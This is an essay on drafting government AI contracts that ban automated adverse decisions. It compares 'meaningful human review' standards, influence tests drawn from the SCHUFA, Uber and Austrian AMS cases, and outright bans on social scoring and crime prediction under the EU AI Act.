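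A defender of the literal line could answer that a company can use vague words in its own policy because it interprets and enforces them itself. BigScience tells those who adopt its licence that enforcement is at their discretion. A negotiated contract is different because the customer has lawyers too, and an agency accused of failing to review "meaningfully" will dispute what the word means. That is a good reason to define the word, but the parties could define it and still keep it in the contract.

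### The price of one click

An agency can easily escape a literal ban. The benefits agency's approval button is enough to put all 300 terminations a day outside the prohibition. If the agency adds a "select all" box, one official can approve 30,000 names in a morning, so human slowness no longer limits the number of terminations. The ban may even encourage nominal review, since the easiest way to comply is to add a person who only clicks the button.

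The literalist replies that careless review is a different wrong, which other rules should address. The Privacy Act already requires agencies to verify the results of computer matching. Claimants can appeal, and managers can discipline an official who approves files unread. If the supplier wants more, it can require careful review in a separate clause, perhaps with time to correct failures, and reserve termination of the contract for decisions in which no human took part, a breach that nobody can deny.

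This is sound drafting advice, since a contract does not need to punish a hurried reviewer and a missing one in the same way. But it justifies limiting the ban to decisions in which no human takes part only if the other rules exist. Some of those rules usually protect a person who loses a benefit, but the contractor's employee who loses a base pass may have only the contract's ban, which would no longer apply once an officer clicked to approve the decision.

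## Ban decisions in which human involvement is not meaningful

A contract can close this gap by stating that a person takes part in a decision only if they could have reached a different result and had what they needed to do so. A security officer who has only a list of names and an "approve" button does not meet this test, so the decision counts as automated and the ban still protects the contractor's employee.

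The reasons for wanting a human involved support this view. A caseworker can notice that a claimant's unexplained income was an insurance payout, can hear the claimant's side over the phone, and has to answer for the result if a judge asks. A click alone provides none of these safeguards. The view still permits decision support, since a caseworker who checks a model's summary against the medical file and then decides has plainly taken part.

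The EU's national data protection authorities finalised joint guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result. The employee's oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so they must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

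### How later laws define the reviewer

Legislators elsewhere have since written their own versions, with different elements and different consequences.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase, though anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Under the British regulator's AI guidance, which predates the Act, reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, look at all the input data and take other factors into account. Ministers can declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a certain kind of review does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A contract that borrowed the UK definition would therefore let a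 UK government customer change what it had promised.

The UK test also matters less than the EU one, because British law now allows most solely automated decisions if the person gets safeguards, such as notice and a chance to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these would include many decisions on disability claims.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect in January 2026, though businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under these rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business whose reviewers do not meet these requirements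 may still use the technology, but it must notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules bind businesses and not state agencies, so a government contract can use them only as a source of wording.

The legislature's original text of New York State's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, allowed agencies to use automated systems for public benefits, or for decisions with a material effect on someone's rights or welfare, only under continued "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the power to approve, deny or modify its decisions. Amendments in early 2025 turned the act mainly into a duty to disclose employment tools and keep an inventory of AI systems. The original definition is still a useful model, but a drafter should check the amended text before citing it as current law.

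Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used for benefits, migration and employment, so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for most such uses. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

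| | EU guidelines, 2018 | UK Act | California | New York, original text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Required | Not specified | Required | Required | Required |
| Competence | To change the decision | Not specified | To interpret and use the output | To understand the system | To understand the system and its output |
| Relevant information | All relevant data | Not specified | Output and other relevant information | Not specified | Not specified beyond the output |
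| Actual consideration | Required | Implied by "meaningful" | Required | Review required, content open | Ability to step in is enough |
| Before the decision takes effect | Implied | Implied | Implied | Not specified | Not required |

**Authority** is the easiest element to fake, because an employer can create it by adding a line to a job description. Suppose the benefits official can approve a termination with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject one. The official has full authority on paper, but the extra steps discourage using it. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes that review fails if the reviewer lacks authority to deviate from the output or has no criteria for interpreting it. A contract could also require that disagreeing with the system take no more steps than agreeing with it.

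**Competence** can mean knowing the software or knowing the subject. California, New York and the AI Act concentrate on the software. An official who has learned that a score of 80 means "probably ineligible", but has never assessed a disability claim, can operate the system correctly and still not recognise a wrong answer. A contract should require both kinds of knowledge.

The 300 daily terminations fail most clearly on **information**. The official cannot see the claimants' files, so the review fails the EU and Californian tests however long it takes. It might pass under Article 14 if the official has been trained to interpret the scores and can reject them. California's wording is probably the best to borrow. The EU's "all the relevant data", taken literally, might require the caseworker to read all 400 pages of a medical file, which would make the summary pointless.

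The AI Act differs from the rest on **actual consideration**. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 requires only "that a human be able to override". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains the difference by the person's role. Article 22 seems to require that every decision pass through a person, whereas an overseer under Article 14 watches a running system and can intervene without handling each case. The paper argues that good supervision of this kind may protect people better than a clerk who rubber-stamps everything.

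Supervising the system as a whole can catch some failures. A supervisor who sees terminations triple overnight may stop the system, while a clerk who sees one case at a time may not notice the increase. But supervision does little for a claimant whose records the agency has confused with a cousin's, because the daily totals still look normal. A contract about decisions on individuals therefore needs to require that a person consider each adverse decision, meaning any decision that takes something from someone, refuses them something or imposes a burden on them. It can also require a supervisor.

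Timing gets the least attention in these rules, though it may matter most to someone living from one payment to the next, whose rent may be overdue before a human reviews the decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and found that 12 gave people a right to human intervention, typically after the decision.

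Uber's software immediately blocked drivers suspected of fraud, before staff considered their cases. In 2021, the Amsterdam district court considered a temporary block too slight to count. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for such blocks. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that no human took part in the blocks and that blocked drivers could not earn. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

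A contract should therefore require the review to finish before the decision takes effect. It may need an exception for emergencies, such as suspending the base pass of someone who has just threatened a colleague, but a decision made under that exception should expire within a day or two unless a person confirms it.

### What Uber could not show

On 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments about Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as real human review. Four drivers had each received a message that Uber had closed their account for fraud. The closures were final and ended the drivers' contracts with Uber and their income from it. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, only the third driver's message described the alleged fraud.

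Uber said people had made these decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Two members of its risk team, based in Kraków, then decided whether to close the account. Under internal protocols, they were to look beyond the software's information to other facts and circumstances to confirm or rule out fraud.

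The district court had accepted this procedure in 2021. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, it found "meaningful human intervention". Both courts required human involvement to be meaningful, but they disagreed about whether Uber had shown that it was.

The appeal judges looked for signs that the staff's work had made a difference, and for three of the four drivers they found very little:

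- Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced these decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, a gap that TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes from the judgment.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.
- There were no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had spoken to after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes in its summary.

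Uber's own documents weakened its case. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, points out that its privacy statement described closing accounts for fraud as an automated decision. The messages to drivers also named no specific conduct, though someone who had investigated a driver could be expected to name a date or a trip.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown its staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions were therefore solely automated and violated Article 22.

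The third driver lost because Uber said, without dispute, that it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. The interview was better evidence than anything Uber offered about the other drivers, but it does not show that the interviewer had the power to keep the account open or considered the driver's answers. An agency that concluded from this case that an interview is enough could add a five-minute phone call to each termination and change nothing else.

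Uber lost because it could not show that it had followed its "robust processes", which it still says included meaningful human review, in these three cases. The court did not find that the Kraków staff had approved closures without reviewing them, and the staff may have investigated every driver carefully.

The third driver also lost the right to an explanation of the algorithm. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), criticises the court for limiting that right to solely automated decisions, since an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides. A contract that requires records only for automated decisions would have a similar flaw, because the agency could call a decision human and then have no records with which anyone could check. The duty to keep records should therefore cover every high-stakes decision in which the system plays a part.

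### Who has to prove that the review was real

Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* reported that drivers' organisations complained in 2021 that the first rulings unduly placed the burden of proof on workers. The complaint had merit, because a driver can say that nobody called but can't know what two people in Kraków read or discussed. If the driver has to prove that the review was not meaningful, the company can win by describing its procedures and withholding its records.

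In the 2023 case, Uber in practice had to prove that its human review was meaningful. This is consistent with the GDPR, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. But the court was weighing the evidence in one case, in which the drivers had already given reasons to think that software had dismissed them, so the ruling doesn't establish that a company must prove its review was meaningful when workers have given no such reasons.

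An AI supplier is in much the same position as the drivers. It may know that the agency's account generated 300 scores in a day, but it cannot see what the official did with them. In a contract dispute, the party alleging a breach usually has to prove it. If a supplier copies the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into its contract but adds nothing about proof, its definition may be better than the one in OpenAI's published clause, but the supplier may still be unable to enforce it.

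The contract can reverse this by stating that a high-stakes decision counts as automated unless the agency's records show that a person reviewed it in the required way. The agency controls these records and should have little difficulty producing them if its review process is real. If it has kept none, it has broken the contract, even if its officials remember reviewing the decision.

### Certificates and tick-boxes

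The serious objection to all these tests is that an agency can follow the procedure they describe without achieving its purpose. Suppose the benefits agency sets out to comply with this section's table. It sends its officials on a two-hour course and files the certificates. It writes "may depart from the system's recommendation" into their job descriptions. It puts a link to the claimant's file beside each name, and a box that reads "I have considered all the relevant information" above the approval button. The agency now has a document for every element, but the official still approves 300 terminations a day.

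*Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) asked how a regulator, or even the organisation itself, could tell whether human input was meaningful. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says it is "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. It also argues that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. On that reasoning, a supplier should not accept a certificate of compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act as proof that a decision was not solely automated.

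*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) finds the same weakness in the UK Act. Some systems refer only the model's low-confidence cases to a human. Those cases may get real attention while high-confidence cases get only nominal approval. Because the Act is vague about what "meaningful" involvement requires, a formal human presence may be enough to avoid its safeguards. Claimants would then get the least help when the model makes a high-confidence error.

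The 2026 fine suggests that regulators find the test hard to apply too. According to CNIL's summary, the Dutch authority penalised temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings, all with a "complete absence of human intervention". The summary does not mention permanent closures for fraud, the kind the appeal court had condemned. The authority may have had other reasons for leaving them out, but it is much easier to prove that no human was involved than that a human reviewer was inattentive.

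The best reply is to combine the burden of proof with records of the official's work. A log can show that the official opened the claimant's file, which documents they read, and what they wrote before deciding, while a certificate shows only that they once attended a course. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends recording how uncertain the model was and "whether and why the human agreed". If the agency's log shows that the official opened ten files in a day and approved 300 terminations, 290 of those decisions were automated, even if the official ticked the box for every one.

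This prevents lazy compliance, but a determined agency could still get around it. It could set each file to open automatically and stay on screen for three minutes. It could also have the model write the official's reasons, since a language model can quickly produce 300 fluent, slightly different paragraphs. So the contract should require reviewers to write the reasons themselves and base them on something in the file that another person can check. Someone outside the unit should then compare a sample of the reasons with the files. For a classified system, that person will need a security clearance, and the supplier may have to accept the result without seeing the cases.

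Real review also costs money. At 20 minutes a case, an official can review 24 cases in an eight-hour day, so the agency would need 13 officials to handle the cases one handles now. Some agencies will object that the system is then not worth buying. The cost falls if only adverse decisions need review, much as in Anthropic's usage policy. If an agency still can't spend 20 minutes reviewing each decision to stop someone's income, it should probably make fewer of those decisions.

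Good records do not help if the reviewer has nothing to contribute. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* notes that meaningful input becomes very difficult if people expect the system to outperform humans. An official who knows the model is right more often than they are has a sensible reason to defer to it, even after reading the whole file. When a decision concerns past facts, the official can still check things the model may have got wrong, such as whether the income belongs to this claimant or whether a doctor's letter arrived last week. But if the score predicts that a contractor's employee will become a security risk within five years, the file may contain nothing that could show the prediction is wrong, and even a competent officer with full authority and enough time would probably follow the score.

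## Ban decisions that the system's output largely determines

If even a conscientious officer would follow the score, the supplier can use an influence test. Under this test, a decision counts as automated when the system's output largely determines the result, no matter who signs it. Suppose the officer studies the file for an hour and then withdraws the base pass because of the five-year prediction. The ban applies if the officer would not have withdrawn the pass had the score been lower.

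An agency can't pass this test with training certificates or a line in a job description, because neither changes how often the score determines the decision. The test also covers outputs that feed into later decisions, as any ban on "social credit" must.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the EU adopted a version of the influence test on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method and disclosed her score (85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023), but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

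The data protection commissioner of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court found that the score met all three conditions of Article 22:

1. The Court read "decision" broadly, because the regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and held that the word can cover the calculation of how likely someone is to repay a loan.
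2. The score rested solely on automated processing, because SCHUFA's software produced it without human help. The Court did not ask what anyone at the bank did afterwards.
3. On the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that the score affects the applicant significantly, at the very least.

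The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision because the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. No employee was involved in that calculation, so the Court did not have to stretch the word "solely" to cover a bank employee's later refusal. The ruling comes close to what the European Parliament had wanted from "solely or predominantly", without changing the text. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that an employee did make the final decision at the bank, and that companies had until then assumed that Article 22 did not apply to them if a human took the last step.

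In paragraphs 61 and 62 of the judgment, the Court explains why it rejected SCHUFA's account. If the score were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22", because the article's safeguards would not apply to a software-generated score that seriously affects people. The Court adds in paragraph 63 that OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which by its own account had made no decision, and that the bank could not have given her one, because banks generally don't know how the agency arrives at a score. A benefits official who can tell a claimant only that "the system gave you 83" is in the same position as the bank.

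The Court did not declare SCHUFA's scoring illegal. It left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised the scoring under one of the exceptions to Article 22, which they seriously doubted.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The judgment never defines "draws strongly". The Court took the phrase from the Wiesbaden court's question and the "almost all cases" finding from the same court's description of the facts. A bank that refuses 95% of people with low scores probably draws strongly on the scores, but it is largely unclear from the judgment whether a bank that refuses 70% does.

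The finding also covers only low scores. A bank might refuse everyone below a cut-off and carefully examine everyone above it. Its staff would then disagree with the score quite often overall, but never when it counts against the applicant. A contract that borrows this test should therefore measure separately how often staff disagree with unfavourable outputs.

A harder problem is that decisions can match the system's output without being influenced by it. A bank may refuse nearly every applicant with a low score because their payslips show that they can't afford the loan, in which case it would have refused them anyway. Whether the score determined the result depends on what the bank would have done if the same applicant had received a different score.

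Whether a score counts as a decision can also differ between customers. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision at a bank that looks at nothing else, but not at one that treats it as one factor among several. The credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows which kind of bank will buy the score. An AI supplier has a similar difficulty, because one customer agency may use a model to sort its post while another uses the same model to end benefits. The supplier has to tie the prohibition to how the agency uses the output, and needs the agency to disclose that use.

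### The Austrian cases

Most of the important follow-up comes from Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the consumer-law post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, IDPC (2025). The Court did not say any more about how strongly a system's output must influence a decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *GDPR ruling has commercial implications for credit reference agencies*, notes that the Austrian court had already accepted that the assessment was a decision.

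The Court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This suggests that a supplier can judge the score's influence by asking how far a different score would have changed what the official did.

A second case is closer to the benefits agency, because the same public body calculated the score and acted on it. Austria's employment service, the AMS, built a system that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work from data such as age group, gender, education, health and care responsibilities. The system then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. People in the low group could not get expensive specialised training. Advisers made the final decision on the grouping, and the service planned to require them to use the system from January 2021.

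The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, and a lower court lifted the ban because advisers made the final decision. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling. The judges reasoned that an adviser's final say did not take the system outside Article 22, because the lender also had the final say in SCHUFA. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had not established what other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them.

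The circumvention argument in SCHUFA relied on there being three parties: a scorer, a bank and an applicant. The Austrian ruling matters for government contracts because the judges applied the same test within a single public body, so an agency there could not avoid it by running the model itself.

On 1 September 2025 the lower court cleared the system again, after examining how advisers were supposed to use it. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers always interviewed the job seeker before finalizing an assessment, and were allowed, and sometimes required, to depart from the calculated score. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices monitored how often advisers made them. The court found "no indications" that advisers would still treat the score as decisive.

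Most of these findings describe powers and procedures, so the court answered a question about influence largely with evidence of meaningful human involvement. Such involvement can reduce the score's influence, since an adviser who has spoken to the job seeker has other information to weigh against it. But Uber also had a good protocol, and figures on how often advisers moved people to another group, and on what they would have done without the score, would have been much better evidence. The ruling had no practical effect on job seekers. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes it as supporting the tool's "continued use", but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already had to delete the data and that the project is over.

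### A refusal within a minute

Also in September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied SCHUFA to the credit agency KSV1870. A man had applied online to an energy company through a switching service. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. By his account, KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, and a letter from the energy company suggested that it automatically refused anyone at 400 or above. When he complained, KSV1870 reviewed the score by hand and lowered it. The energy company eventually offered him a different tariff, but by then he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere.

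KSV1870 argued that it had no power over the refusal. The authority held that the score was still an automated decision, and that it was unlawful because KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no statute authorising it. The authority barred KSV1870 from calculating such scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consented.

The energy company had automatically refused him, but the authority found that the company had not breached Article 22. The company received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Handling even 6,000 manually, at 30 minutes each, would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees. The authority thought this unreasonable, so it accepted that automation was necessary for entering into the contract.

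A drafter should be wary of that reasoning because it becomes a stronger excuse as more people are put at risk. A benefits agency with 100,000 claims, for example, could make the same argument more forcefully. A phrase such as "where practicable" in the supplier's clause would be enough to allow that argument.

On 11 June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) limited the reach of these cases. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain how the score worked. A lower court ordered an explanation because such scores were generally a decisive factor for the agency's customers. The higher court annulled the order, holding that the lower court first had to find that somebody had made a particular decision about this man, that the score had materially guided it, and that it had affected him significantly. The mere possibility was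 not enough, as the higher court had already held in December 2025.

The case concerned a right to information, so it made some sense to start from the individual who was asking. An AI supplier that had to prove a breach through an individual case would first have to find a claimant whom the score had harmed, without access to any files. The supplier would do better to define the breach by a pattern, such as the share of unfavourable outputs in a month that end in adverse decisions.

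### Ten thousand claims

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims in a month. A model clears 9,000, which the agency pays at once. The model sends the other 1,000 to officials, who refuse 950 and approve 50. Because officials made every refusal, the agency can truthfully report that software has never refused anybody.

The model alone decided the 9,000 claims that it cleared. A literal ban on automated decisions would cover these claims unless the drafter limited it to adverse decisions, and it would not cover any refusals. Officials made the decision for the 50 claimants they approved, but the model had already delayed those claimants' money.

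The 950 are harder to place. A claimant whom the model cleared had no chance of refusal, and one whom it flagged had a 95% chance, which looks very much like "almost all cases". But suppose a second team of officials reads the same 1,000 files without knowing that the model flagged them:

- If the second team refuses 900, the flag added about 50 refusals. The model mostly picked out claims that were going to fail, and the officials decided them.
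- If the second team refuses 300, the flag added about 650. For roughly two-thirds of the people who lost their claims, the decision came when the model flagged them.

The agency would report the same 950 refusals in both cases. Even in the first case, the model's output determined which claimants faced any scrutiny. If the model flags weak claims from one district and clears equally weak ones from another, only the first district's claimants lose money, and the officials can't see the difference because they never receive the cleared claims.

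In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who study data protection and technology, identified five complications that processes of this kind create for Article 22. First, an organisation may give most people's cases proper human attention but leave others entirely to software. Second, it may be unclear which step is "the decision". Third, lawyers can disagree about whether a step is significant because it could harm someone or only if it actually does. The Austrian court chose actual harm in 2026, at least for the right to an explanation. Fourth, an early automated step can rule out some outcomes before a human is involved. Fifth, attention to the final step can distract people from the earlier ones.

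Allocating something scarce shows most clearly how a system can close off outcomes. Suppose an agency has 1,000 places on a training scheme. The model ranks 10,000 applicants, and officials carefully read the top 1,500 applications and choose 1,000. The ranking eliminated the other 8,500 people before any official saw their names, yet the process would pass a test of meaningful human involvement that looked only at the officials' work.

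Binns and Veale doubted that courts could produce clear and consistent answers for many realistic processes. A contract has an advantage because the parties can describe one particular process before it starts. For each group of people who may end up worse off, the parties can ask which step largely settles the result and whether a person has considered the case by then.

### A summary instead of a score

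Now suppose the model writes a one-page summary of each of the 10,000 files instead of flagging anyone, and officials decide every claim from the summaries. The model gives no scores or recommendations, so officials have nothing to override, and an override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change) can't reveal a problem.

On page 212 of a claimant's 400-page file, a specialist writes that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. The model's summary of the file mentions the appointment but leaves out that sentence. A competent official with plenty of time relies on the summary and refuses the claim. The omission in effect decided the claim, although the official and the claimant may never find out about it.

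The agency can test for this by having a second team decide a sample of claims from the complete files. It can also have the model summarise the same file twice, since language models often word things differently each time. If officials approve the claim after reading one summary and refuse it after reading the other, the model's wording determined the decision.

SCHUFA is less certain to cover the summary. The Court ruled on a probability value, which is clearly profiling. A summary that describes the claimant as "able to manage most daily tasks" also evaluates a person and is arguably profiling, but a list of documents in date order is not. A contract can avoid this question by defining an output to include any text that the system writes about a person and that an official uses in deciding.

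### What other laws call a strong influence

Lawmakers have tried several phrases for how much the output must influence a decision. The White House memorandum M-25-21 treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. "Principal" suggests that the output must be among the main reasons for the decision.

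Colorado's 2024 AI act set a lower threshold. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, and defined this as a factor that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. This definition did not require proof that the output had altered the outcome. The legislature postponed the act, and in 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a law that applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences such decisions.

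Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words to define an exemption. A system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decision-making. The exemption is for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as indexing files or translating documents, and it excludes any system that profiles people.

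| Wording | What follows if it applies | The flag before the 950 refusals | The one-page summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Draws strongly" (SCHUFA) | A ban, with exceptions | Covered if the flag drives the refusals | Uncertain |
| "Principal basis" (M-25-21) | Minimum safeguards | Covered if officials rely mainly on the flag | Probably covered if officials read nothing else |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, 2024) | Duties for developers and users | Covered | Covered |
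| "Materially influencing" (AI Act) | Duties for high-risk systems | Covered, because the model profiles people | Depends on whether it evaluates the claimant |

Only SCHUFA uses its phrase to define a ban. The others use theirs to trigger duties, such as assessing risks or telling people about the system, and a broad threshold does little harm when it only adds some paperwork. A supplier can sensibly require record-keeping when the output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, but the prohibition needs a narrower threshold, closer to "principal basis".

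### A useful tool is supposed to change results

An agency might object that this approach is confused, because nobody would pay for a tool that never affected a decision. Colorado's legislators evidently saw the problem, and their 2024 act exempted calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Whether the exemption applies therefore still depends on the definition.

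The prohibition covers only adverse decisions that the output *largely* determines. How the tool changes the result also matters. If the model identifies a contradiction between page 212 and the claim form, the official can read page 212 and base the decision on it. The tool may have changed the result completely, but the reason for the decision is in the file, where the claimant can dispute it. If the model only produces a score of 83, the official has no reason except the score. One practical test is to delete the output from the record and see whether what remains would justify the decision.

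The contract can exempt calculations that apply a fixed legal rule to facts that a person has checked, because in those cases the output should determine the result. For example, if the law sets a payment by formula and an official has established the claimant's income, nobody gains from having the official calculate the payment by hand.

Accurate systems pose a harder problem. A limit on how often officials agree with the system would penalise the best systems most, since officials have good reason to follow a model that is right 99 times in 100. An agency could also easily evade the limit by ordering its officials to reject one finding in ten at random, which would lower the agreement rate but help only a few claimants, by chance.

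The supplier can't solve this by writing in the contract that the score is only one factor. Credit agencies' contracts have long said this, and some require a "human in the loop", but Pinsent Masons warns that such terms may not help if decisions always follow the score in practice. The firm also thinks it highly unlikely that credit agencies could audit their customers' decisions, because of the cost and because customers would refuse.

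A high rate of agreement therefore works better as a trigger for review than as a breach of the contract. Once officials follow more than a set share of the model's adverse outputs, the agency would have to show, for a sample of cases, that evidence other than the output justifies the decision. The benefits agency can often do this from a claimant's records. The security officer who has only a prediction usually can't, so the employee would keep the pass.

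## Ban named uses outright, and decide what counts as high-stakes

A supplier can avoid most arguments about how closely a person reviewed the model's output, and how much it influenced the decision, by listing the uses it forbids. If the contract bars the Department from rating contractors' employees for trustworthiness, the base-pass scheme is a breach whether the security officer studied each file for an hour or clicked through 300 names. The supplier only has to prove what the Department used the model for. France's 1978 ban on computer profiles in court decisions worked the same way.

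An outright ban makes the most sense for uses where review can't do much good, such as predicting whether an employee will become a security risk within five years.

### Europe's ban on social scoring

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. According to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission followed them two days later with non-binding guidelines. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* set out the conditions, which for a government body amount to these:

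1. An AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
2. The resulting score leads to worse treatment, or could do so.
3. The treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

One example in the guidelines is a town that rates its residents' trustworthiness, partly on whether they return library books late or volunteer too little, and withdraws benefits from people with low ratings.

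The second condition is easy to meet. Singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection counts as unfavourable treatment, even if it does the person no particular harm. The organisation that produces the score can also be different from the one that acts on it, as in SCHUFA. The ban therefore covers upstream outputs that a ban on "decisions" might miss.

Even the ban on social scoring can depend on how much a score influences the decision. Where an authority combines a trustworthiness score with a human assessment, the European Commission thinks the ban applies only if the score plays "a sufficiently important role in the final decision". That is about as vague as "draws strongly". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* suggests that Dutch guidance on "meaningful human intervention" could also help decide whether a score falls under the ban. An agency accused of social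 scoring could therefore still end up describing its review process.

The ban also does not cover lawful evaluations that use relevant data for a specific purpose. A welfare agency may estimate the risk of fraud from information relevant to the benefit, but not from a spouse's nationality or whether the household has an internet connection. If the model behind the 300 daily terminations uses only income and household records, it is probably not social scoring, even if the official reads very little.

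The parties will also dispute what counts as "relevant". In the guidelines' example of a labour agency that scores unemployed people, age and education are relevant, but marital status and data on chronic illness have no apparent connection to the purpose. Yet chronic illness can affect someone's chance of finding work, and Austria's AMS used health data for that reason. A contract can prevent this argument by attaching a list of the data the system may use. It can also borrow the guidelines' rule that a system's provider and user must show a supervisory authority that their scoring is legitimate.

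### "Solely" returns in the ban on predicting crime

Article 5 also bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. "Solely" here refers to the information behind the prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to whether a person took part in the decision. An officer's signature adds no facts about the suspect, so it should not exempt the system from the ban.

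An agency can instead try to avoid the ban by adding a fact. Suppose a police force predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, which the European Commission's guidelines give as an example of a system that is probably illegal. The force then adds a column for unpaid parking tickets and argues that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on a profile. Under the guidelines, any added elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful", which in particular suggests objective, verifiable facts established beforehand. The parking tickets would presumably fail this test, but it is less clear whether an arrest from ten years ago would.

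The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. This exemption is sensible, since a detective who has a bank transfer from a known smuggler may need a model to search the suspect's other accounts. A contract could keep the exemption but drop the word "solely" from the Act's ban, by barring any prediction of individual wrongdoing unless the facts would justify the suspicion without the prediction. That would protect the contractor's employee whose five-year rating is based on debts and foreign relatives. The AI Act would not protect that employee, because it exempts national security uses.

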